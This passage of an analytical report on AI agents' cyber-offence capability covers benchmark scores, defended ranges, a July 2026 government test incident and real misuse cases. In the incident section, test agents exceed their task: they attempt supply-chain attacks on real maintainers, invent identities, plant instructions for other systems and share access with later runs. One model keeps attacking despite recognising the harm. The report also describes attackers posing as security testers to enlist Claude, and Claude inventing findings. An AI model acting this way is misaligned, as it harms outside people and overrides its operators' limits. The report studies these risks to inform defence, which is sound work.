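Irregular assigns the difficulty labels by predicting how hard each challenge will be, and its predictions were not very accurate for these models. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. A score of zero on Elite is still informative, but the step up in difficulty to Elite could be larger or smaller than the name suggests.

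Another of Irregular's tests, CyScenarioBench, is closer to the institute's ranges. It measures whether a model can carry an operation through several stages, adapting its plan and recovering from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In figures Epoch AI collected in June, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero.

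Scores on Irregular's short, separate challenges rose much less than those on the long scenarios. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, they rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. This fits pⁿ, where small improvements in the steps produce a large improvement in the whole. The evidence is only suggestive, because the short challenges are not the actual steps of the long scenarios.

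GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, although its average success rate was 59%. An attacker who can keep retrying unnoticed will eventually succeed in about 9 in 10 scenarios, but if the first failure alerts the victim, the chance of success is closer to the average.

### Missed targets and uneven runs

Agents look less capable in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fudan University in China. It presents an open set of tests that the researchers built in June. In the first part, an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in 15 real web applications, which contain 110 weaknesses known to the researchers. In the second, it starts from an entry point in one of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 internal computers between them, and tries to extend its control.

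The researchers tested six combinations of model and scaffolding. The best, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. All six often missed parts of the applications that were not obvious from the outside. Results varied between runs, and long chains of steps tended to fail.

More concrete hints, which could include the location and type of a weakness, raised GPT-5.5's scores to 33.0% and 46.3%. This suggests that poor searching explains a good part of the failures. But even with these hints, the agent failed at two-thirds of the web tasks, so other problems could account for many of the remaining failures.

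These results are hard to compare with Zero Energy because they concern older models. GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in 3 out of 10 runs, came before both GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models. The web test also scores agents on finding as many weaknesses as possible, whereas an intruder may need only one. A score of 16.1%, though poor for a security inspection, could therefore be more than enough for a break-in.

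The study is more useful for interpreting the institute's setup error. GPT-5.5 scored about half as high at attacking applications from outside as at spreading through a network from within. The two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but getting in clearly took real work, so a head start that skips some of it could matter a good deal.

Liu and colleagues also put defences in some of their networks, including decoy systems that exist only to catch intruders. Agents sometimes got around protective software on individual machines, but they also interacted with decoys and left warning signs that a defender could have seen.

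### From a quiet range to a defended network

Long plans work because an agent can fail and try again, and a defending team limits its freedom to do so. With unlimited retries, the agent that completes 95% of steps would eventually finish every time on a range with no defenders. If defenders notice one in ten of its failed attempts and remove it when they do, it finishes 32 steps about 85% of the time. If they notice half, it finishes 44% of the time. If they notice every failure, it finishes 19% of the time, the same as if it could not retry.

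Defenders can also notice steps that succeed. If each step carried a 2% chance of discovery, discovery alone would end nearly half of all 32-step attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for a current model. But they show that an agent with a perfect score on a test range without active defenders could get almost any score on a defended one.

The best clue so far is in Irregular's short challenges, one group of which tests evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on that group and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, did better on nearly everything else Irregular measured, often by a lot. If evasion has not improved while the other skills have, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models on Zero Energy may overstate how much the danger has grown for a company with a competent security team. This evidence comes from only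 one group of challenges and one pair of models, which did not include OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra.

One published figure covers attacks on a cyber range that responds to the attacker. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network, when the company's automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes its own AI security software, so it has an interest in the result. The finding that the defence worked much better in some networks than in others is perhaps more believable than either the 0% or the 55%.

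A better test would run the same model on the same network many times, with a security team on duty in half of the runs. The team should not know when an attack is coming, and simulated employees should produce enough ordinary traffic to cause false alarms, since an intruder is easy to spot when nobody else is using the network. Some runs should start outside the network and others from a foothold inside it. The testers would record whether the agent reached its objective before the team removed it, how long it went unnoticed, and whether it could get back in after being removed. Human experts should attempt the same attack, because a 30% success rate shows more skill if experts manage 10% than if they manage 90%.

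Even a dozen runs could be informative. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without a responding team and in none of 12 against one, its true success rate against that team would very probably be below 22%. Testing several kinds of team would take more effort, but results are likely to differ considerably between a hospital with two IT staff and a bank with a round-the-clock security centre. In April the AI Security Institute said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy supplied the hardened network, but a responding team has not yet been added.

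How much a low success rate reduces the risk depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. Suppose that defenders cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success to one run in ten and that a failed run costs as much as a successful one. Each success would then cost about $1,700 on average. A criminal who can choose among thousands of similar companies might pay that. An intelligence service that wants one particular network would face a 90% chance of failing on its first attempt, and the failure might warn the network's owner.

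## Tools and network access and what they add

The two models that got through Zero Energy had tools but no internet connection. Tools let a model act on a computer and learn from the result, while a network connection determines which other computers and people its actions can reach.

### Acting and seeing the result

The employee who used a chatbot to update the museum's website had to copy each error message back into the chat, whereas the agent saw the results of its own actions. Retries make long attacks feasible, and they depend on this feedback. A model that only describes actions has no way to detect a failed step unless a person reports the result, which limits the attack to the speed at which that person works.

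Automated attack software existed before language models. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the difference is that agents adapt, revising their next action as results come in. Older systems ran a workflow written in advance, and a person had to update the rules when it stopped working.

*APT-Agent* (2026) provides some evidence of how much correcting failed steps helps an agent that automates penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The complete agent succeeded in 59 of 70 attempts (84%). It succeeded in 50 (71%) without the component that corrects failed steps, and in 38 (54%) when the component that removes repeated actions was also taken out. The drop from 84% to 54% is too large to attribute to chance, but the drop from 84% to 71% is less certain, because a gap of that size would occur by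 chance about one time in fifteen.

### The same model with different tools

A model with no tools fails any test that requires action, so comparing it with an agent would reveal little. Researchers instead compare larger and smaller sets of tools, mostly on ordinary programming. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a full set of tools improved success by 23.2% over a command line alone on a benchmark of software repairs. On a second benchmark, which was mostly command-line work, the command line alone did 6.7% better.

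The first gap arose because training had accustomed the model to certain tools, and it kept calling them when they were unavailable. A model from the French company Mistral ended 32.8% of its command-line-only runs on the repair benchmark without editing any files, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set of tools. A tool therefore helps most when it suits the task and the model's training, and an extra one can hinder the model.

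Hacking scores also depend on scaffolding. The developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls its model's score "a property of the harness as much as of the model" (a harness is roughly the same as scaffolding) and accepts that a stronger harness could raise it materially. If two models are tested in different scaffolding, the difference in their scores may have little to do with either model.

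Written guidance seems to add less than working tools. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) re-analysed 180 runs of an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent had one of four amounts of written guidance. The gap between the least and the most guidance was 8.9 percentage points, well within the range of chance, although such guidance reportedly adds 16.2 points on average in other fields. The paper's explanation is that the tools' quick, precise feedback provided the correction that guidance would otherwise provide. That fits the results for APT-Agent. But a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. If the runs were split evenly, 8.9 points is a difference of four runs in 45.

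*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that agents weaken three limits on conventional testing tools at once, which no earlier kind of attack tool had done. Somebody could list everything a conventional tool might do, the operator fixed its target, and only people with some skill could use it. When one limit failed, the others could compensate. For example, a network scanner can disrupt the delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can access a power plant's network. How much the limit on targets weakens depends heavily on the agent's network access, because an agent on a sealed network can do little to the outside world, however unpredictable it is.

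### What a connection adds

An agent on the open internet can download software it lacks and look up how an unfamiliar system works. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much outside information helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2% of a set of security challenges unaided and 46.4% when the researchers supplied written accounts of solutions as hints. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 33.0% to 39.7%. Current models are far stronger and may need such help less. An agent online would also have to find the right page itself, and it would find no published solution for breaking into a particular company's network.

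Network access also lets an agent affect more people and systems, and it gives separate agents a place to leave messages for one another. All of this happened during a British government test in July 2026, though nobody had asked for it.

### The July 2026 incident

To compare an existing cyber range with a new one, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on them in 122 runs, with open internet access and the providers' cyber filters off. AISI chose both settings to measure the models' full ability under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

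Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent events.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people download and trust. It proposed a change to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and left instructions where other automated systems might pick them up.

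One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. This complicates estimates of success over repeated attempts, which treat each run as independent. If agents can reuse what earlier ones built, even failed attempts may make the next one more likely to succeed.

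People stopped the worst attempt. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and the fake accounts did not change that decision. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it judged that several cases came close because safety had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

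AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a very hard task. Errors in the instructions made it worse in some runs by leading the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The errors don't fully explain it, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told the models to leave real people alone, because that instruction had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

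AISI also warned against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent's reasoning treated the outside world as real rather than as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated that last uncertainty by simulating the moment before the attack. They edited the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even after 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack to the notes reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25. Confusion about what was real therefore explains only part of the behaviour. The researchers think the model's reasoning was biased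 towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they didn't have access to the training details that might confirm or rule this out.

Other developers had similar problems that summer. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude was told during a test that it had no internet connection, but a configuration error gave it one. Anthropic searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further cases as severe. Jungco notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July also gained access to four other public services during the same test.

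### What the 29.2% figure counts

AISI next tested this behaviour with simulated internet access. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), another language model made up the response to every command, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach any real systems. An automated process wrote 100 scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour. In most of them, GPT-6 Astra started with notes on a difficult security challenge that every previous attempt had failed to solve. AISI ran each scenario five times, again with the provider's filters off.

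*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the shares of runs in which the model attempted to deliver malicious code to a project outside its task, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it, so the attacks in the headline did not necessarily all succeed. AISI chose scenarios that would provoke such attempts, so the rates do not show how often they would occur in ordinary use. The rates may be too low for those scenarios, since some runs used up their budget at earlier stages, such as creating a false identity.

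Attempts fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. It tested this change on the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing. With the original instructions, GPT-6 Astra had asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs on these scenarios. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs.

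The main doubt about the test is that the model may have acted differently because it recognised a simulation. In a later round, Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fake in its reasoning in 89% of runs. Its rate of attempts in that round was 32%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four models. Three of those four are Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect a test of their behaviour, and the researchers could not tell how much this contributed to their lower rates.

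The models also differed in why they did not complete attacks. The reasoning of Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account, while that of the other five models mostly referred to the limits of the task or the harm. A model that stops only at practical obstacles will probably go further when its owner gives it more tools and wider access, so a low rate of completed attacks by these three models in one setting is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

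### From unintended actions to misuse

None of these attacks was misuse, because nobody wanted them. In setting out the safeguards GPT-6 Astra needs, OpenAI treats malicious use and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm. The July incident is still good evidence of what access makes possible. With an internet connection and no person directing it, an agent researched strangers, invented identities, wrote to people, submitted code to a public project and left resources that other agents then used. A malicious user could ask an agent to do these things outright. The incident doesn't show that the attacks would succeed, since the most serious attempts failed. The simulated test adds little on that point, because a language model playing a maintainer is a poor guide to how a real maintainer would respond.

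These rates measure how often a model exceeded its instructions, not how often people will misuse agents. A criminal's instructions would include the attack, and the rates don't show whether a model would comply or refuse. The amount of misuse depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get round the safeguards that AISI had switched off, and whether an agent serves them better than their existing methods.

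### Limiting what an agent may do

Internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI has since required staff to justify it for each evaluation. AISI is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly tell businesses that an agent's risk depends on its privileges. Under the security principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the accounts, files and connections that its job requires. The rule covers what an agent can read as well as where it can connect. AISI found in April that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could infer the institute's name and a human operator's identity from inside an isolated environment.

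A command line is harder to restrict than a fixed list of functions. As *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains, a command line lets an agent run any code, so the owner has to control what that code can access. A fixed list confines the agent to actions the owner has approved, but it slows the agent down when the functions have to be called one at a time.

There is some evidence that enforced limits work. *PACE* (2026) tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent. Attacks succeeded in 37.4% of cases without a defence and in none once software checked the agent's actions against its permissions. On another benchmark, one kind of attack succeeded 8.3% of the time with or without these checks, although a different defence from the same paper stopped it. These results come from one fairly small model. An agent with no permissions would also score zero,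 so the figures mean most when the agent can still do its job. Even so, comparison with the simulated supply-chain test suggests that enforced limits may be more reliable than instructions. In that test, a sentence about scope still left 4 attempts in 49 runs, because it worked only when the model followed it. An enforced limit holds whether or not the model follows instructions.

Least privilege does much less to stop people who run their own agents, because they set the permissions. Against misuse, it mostly helps potential victims by limiting what an intruder can do with a stolen account or a hijacked agent. In the Australian agency's example of the malicious insider, an agent meant to install updates did not need permission to delete security logs.

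## Human oversight and how much direction real attacks still need

People who run their own agents decide how closely to supervise them. Supervision takes time and sometimes skill, so the less of it an agent needs, the more victims one person can attack. The public cases range from a criminal who directed an agent throughout to a system that Google believes broke into websites with no human involved. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security services, and they describe the human's role in different ways.

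### An extortionist with 17 victims

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal, whom it calls GTG-2002, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic used the term "vibe hacking" for attacks in which the operator sets a general goal, such as collecting data from a network, and leaves the agent to work out the details. GTG-2002 started with stolen access to the victims' networks, and Anthropic said later that year that a person had remained "very much in the loop".

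Anthropic did not say what percentage of the work the human did, but the ratio of 17 victims to one operator is arguably more useful. It would be more useful still if we knew how many hours the operator spent on each victim. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders had little to check.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented case is the campaign in which attackers posed as security testers to get Claude to cooperate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out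 its extent, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

The attackers wrote a framework that divided each intrusion into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. A person entered a target, and Claude explored the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found. It worked on several targets at once and kept records that let it resume an operation days later.

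People made the decisions at three main points. They approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

Anthropic also gives times for two parts of the operation. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. The human share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the overall estimate. Setting up the campaign may explain some of the difference, because people did most of that work.

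Claude also made mistakes that the attackers had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because every result had to be checked. The human reviews served partly as that check.

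Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successes among about 30 targets, which suggests that most of the attempts failed, although it may have missed some intrusions. It did not explain how many failures were due to Claude's errors, to the victims' defences, or to Anthropic closing the accounts.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users, who got refusals and made-up answers. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the attackers had invented nothing and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems.

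Tentler's objection is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic described a model that often failed and made things up. The attackers did not need a reliable agent if they could try many targets and check the results. Anthropic also agrees with part of Beaumont's objection, as it found that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them.

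The lack of technical evidence is a more serious problem. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. That may have helped them, but it does not let the public check Anthropic's account. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence for attributing the attack to the Chinese state.

Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, the only activity it could see. Its records would not have included the hours people spent writing the framework or using other tools. They would also have missed the work of other teams, to which the group seems to have passed its access after the first intrusions. The framework tracked each attack and managed the transitions between phases, so some of what looks like Claude's planning was human planning written into the software beforehand.

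Anthropic treats the pace of several operations per second as proof that Claude was working autonomously. (Its announcement originally said thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this the next day.) That pace rules out a person typing each request. But ordinary scanning software can work at least as fast, so the pace is better evidence of automation than of good judgement.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its account of the campaign, because it advises security teams to use AI for defence and sells AI that they could use. But it also had to admit that spies had used its product to break into companies and government agencies, which is bad publicity. Its commercial interest is a reason to ask for more evidence, not to think that it made the campaign up.

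### What people did in the 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists the report's five main hacking cases, roughly from most to least human direction.

| Group | Targets and results | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European government and defence bodies; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated workflows |
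| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations; student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency | Developed tools and took part in intrusions; research and data collection continued while they were away |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, then attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days | Set the limits for each target; some agents then attacked without supervision |
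| GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist | 42 targets connected with European politics; internal access to at least 14 | Built tools with Claude and set agents to work on the targets |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider; over a terabyte from another company | Set general goals and often left the details to the agents |

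The order is approximate because the amount of direction varied within each operation. For example, it would be misleading to call the Russian espionage group's whole operation "human-directed" or "autonomous". A person chose the targets, but scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and collected victims' files with no human involvement. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

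The ShinyHunters cases are the strongest evidence that agents can replace expertise as well as effort. According to Anthropic, the operators very often may not have understood the networks they were in and relied on the AI for the specifics. In one operation, they collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. GTG-1002's operators had supervised their agents much more closely, reviewing the findings before each intrusion could proceed.

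Anthropic found that people had kept control of what mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from stolen data. It also warned that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. A person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it described.

These cases are poor evidence of how common each arrangement is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. They may also understate what agents could do on their own. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, and the strongest models in the AI Security Institute's tests needed no human help.

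Outsiders can check more of this report than of the 2025 one. For several groups, Anthropic published network addresses and other indicators of compromise, which Beaumont had found missing from the earlier report. Microsoft had also independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Victims can use an address to recognise an intruder, but not to tell whether a person or an agent decided to break in.

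### Evidence from the attackers' own servers

Attackers sometimes leave their own servers open to the internet, which lets investigators see how the attackers worked. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three such servers, which the security company TrendAI examined. The servers held target lists, results, activity logs and records of the commands the attackers ran. TrendAI found no evidence that the same people were behind all three.

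On one server, an experienced operator used AI only to help write tools and scripts, in at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. On another, a person led a 24-day campaign with help from a language model and stole land records, email data and passwords. The last server ran CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for testing defences. The tool divided the work among 44 agents, from exploring targets to taking data and writing reports.

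In a short period in October, CyberStrikeAI checked at least 19 organisations for usable weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. That is a lot for a short campaign, but checking for weaknesses is not the same as breaking in. The clearest theft on the three servers came from the campaign that a person led, which fits Anthropic's warning about autonomy and harm. The comparison is only suggestive because the campaigns had different targets and durations.

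Although TrendAI sells security products and so has an interest in making the threat sound serious, its conclusion was fairly restrained. It thinks AI has given attackers a larger workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

### The attack with nobody in the loop

On September 8, Google's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had used several agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attackers first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built the agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator, but Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

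By October 30, Google had enough cases of highly automated intrusions to issue separate advice for defenders in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which responded to attackers' adoption of ready-made agent frameworks. The November 16 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that Google's analysts believe was the first run by AI with no person involved at any stage. The system, which they named "exploit_agent", used several language models to work out flaws from newly published security fixes, write attack code and run it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian-language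 comments, but it did not name a group or a state.

Otto gives no number of victims, so the success rate is unknown. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the server held data taken from victims, which suggests that at least some intrusions worked.

It is also unclear how much of the attack ran unattended after the break-in. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the code to exploit it and using that code to gain access. The server also held scripts for exploring a compromised system and keeping access to it. Her description does not establish whether those scripts also ran unattended or what the attackers did with the data afterwards. An end-to-end attack has to reach its objective, so the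 public details are stronger evidence that the break-in ran unattended than that the whole attack did.

Somebody also had to build the system, connect it to the language models and decide what it should attack. One comment on the server gave the installer instructions on where to enter the access keys for those models. People were therefore not involved while the system ran, but they had done a good deal of work in advance. They have to do that work only once, however many websites the system attacks.

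Riley reports, as Britain's NCSC also observed, that agents running without restrictions are noisy, which makes an unattended attack easier to detect. A person watching each step could stop an agent before it did something conspicuous, but would also slow it down. Maschmeyer describes a similar trade-off between speed and control.

Part of the apparent jump between Google's September and November reports could be luck. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operators left a server exposed. More careful attackers may have run similar systems earlier without anyone noticing, so the September statement was weak evidence that no such attacks had happened. The timing does fit earlier forecasts. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), published exactly a year before Google's announcement, reported that experts had been saying for months that fully autonomous attacks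 were 12 to 18 months away.

Google sells security services through its Mandiant unit, so it also benefits when companies take such threats seriously. It published a translated image of the Russian comments, but outsiders cannot inspect the server. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the findings for Information Age, was more cautious than some headlines. He said only that the attacker had configured the system to turn a published fix into "an attempted break-in" without a person directing every stage.

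### Switzerland's five cases

Reports from the Swiss government are a useful addition because it has no AI products to sell. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed cases on November 24 in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later, its director, Florian Schütz, put the total at five attacks, four of them successful. Three were aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded.

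Success in these cases meant getting into the victims' IT systems. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruptions, and the attackers are unknown. It also notes that the two announcements differ without explanation, since the agency had originally said every known attack had succeeded. The simplest explanation is that somebody reported a fifth, unsuccessful attack between the two.

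Four successes in five attacks do not imply a success rate of 80%, because the victims came forward voluntarily. An organisation that has lost control of its systems has more reason to call the authorities than one that stopped the attack. Some victims may also not have realised that an agent was involved.

The Swiss cases also provide little evidence of how much people directed the attacks. The NCSC wrote that the attackers had acted "with the assistance of an AI agent", which could describe anything from GTG-2002 to exploit_agent. It did not name the victims or publish any record of what people did. Victims would find it hard to supply such a record, because they can see that an intruder works very fast and changes methods within seconds, but not whether a person is watching the agent.

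In the same week, Italy's national incident response team went further, reporting that in cases it had observed directly, agents broke into many systems within a few hours. It described such agents as working in parallel without human input. The team's bulletin supports Google's finding and comes from a public body, but it has the same limitation if its evidence came only from victims' networks.

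Schütz's view is close to the known-attacks argument. He says that agents "cannot get into a system" unless it has a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). His agency wants organisations to install critical fixes within 24 hours.

### Why the automated share is a poor measure

An agent's share of the work depends on how the work is measured. Anthropic estimated that people supplied 10 to 20% of the effort in the GTG-1002 campaign, but in its two examples they supplied at most 14% of the time. Measured by number of actions, the human share would be close to zero, because people gave only a few approvals while Claude made thousands of requests. An agent can also raise its share by doing useless work. The credentials that Claude invented took effort to produce and then to check, but they did not help the attackers.

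Even an accurate percentage of the work done by an agent would not show whether people were still the bottleneck. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of work, ten of which need an expert, and a gang has one expert who works 40 hours a week. The gang can manage at most four intrusions a week, however many assistants it hires. If an agent takes over the assistants' 90 hours, it does 90% of the work, but the limit is still four. If it instead takes over five of the expert's ten hours, it does only 5% of the work, but the limit doubles to eight.

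Automating the same 90% of the work can also let an attacker complete ten times as many intrusions. An expert who does all 100 hours of work alone can complete one intrusion every two and a half weeks. If an agent does the 90 routine hours, the expert can complete four a week. The effect of automation depends on which kind of labour the attacker was short of, which the percentage doesn't show.

The importance of the human role therefore depends on how hard the remaining choices are. Someone approving an intrusion could weigh the target's value against the risk of discovery, or just glance at a summary and agree, and two to ten minutes is long enough for either. The people in the GTG-1002 campaign contributed much more than their share of the effort suggests if they often rejected Claude's recommendations and were right to do so, but they mainly slowed the campaign down if they approved everything.

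People may keep control of decisions that an agent could make without them. An intelligence service would want to decide for itself which foreign ministry to break into, even if an agent could choose equally well, because a mistake might cause a diplomatic crisis. Criminals likewise have obvious reasons to keep control of the money. Anthropic's finding that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them therefore does not show that the agents were unable to make those decisions.

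How much human direction an attack needs probably depends on the kind of attack. An attacker who will take any victim with a known flaw has few difficult choices to make, since a failed attempt matters little and another target is always available. The exploit_agent and Italian cases suggest that such attacks already need almost no human direction for each additional victim. In the published cases of espionage against a chosen target, people still make the main decisions, and the evidence cannot show whether the attackers need this or prefer it.

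### Records that would settle the question

No single organisation holds all the evidence. A model provider has the text that went into and out of its model but cannot see the attacker's other tools or conversations. A victim has records of what happened on its own network, but not of who decided it. The attacker's server may contain the commands and the approvals, which is why TrendAI's three servers are so informative. Police who seize computers may also find messages between the people involved.

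Investigators could learn a lot by matching these records for even one campaign. With reliable times for each action, they could separate what people typed from what the framework sent automatically. They could then count how many people took part, how many hours they spent on each victim, and how long the agents ran without instructions. They should separately count the hours spent building the framework, because an attacker can reuse it against many victims. They would also need a list of every organisation the group attacked, including those where the attack failed.

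The most useful record would show, for each approval, what the agent recommended, whether the person agreed, and what happened next. Researchers could then recreate some of these decisions on a cyber range and let the agent proceed without a person. If the agent did about as well, the human approvals had added little, but if it got caught or wasted days on credentials it had invented, the people had been making the difficult decisions.

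For each case they disrupt, providers could publish the number of targets, the number of human messages per target, and how often a person overruled the agent. These figures would not help attackers. An independent body such as the AI Security Institute could check them against the full transcripts in private. That would have answered many of the objections to Anthropic's 2025 report.

This would not work for attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no provider has the transcripts. Google has already seen suspected activity of this kind by a group with alleged links to China, which installed such models in cloud systems it had broken into, where the providers could not monitor them. Evidence about those attacks will have to come from victims, police seizures and servers that attackers accidentally leave unsecured.

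## Who gains among beginners, skilled attackers and defenders

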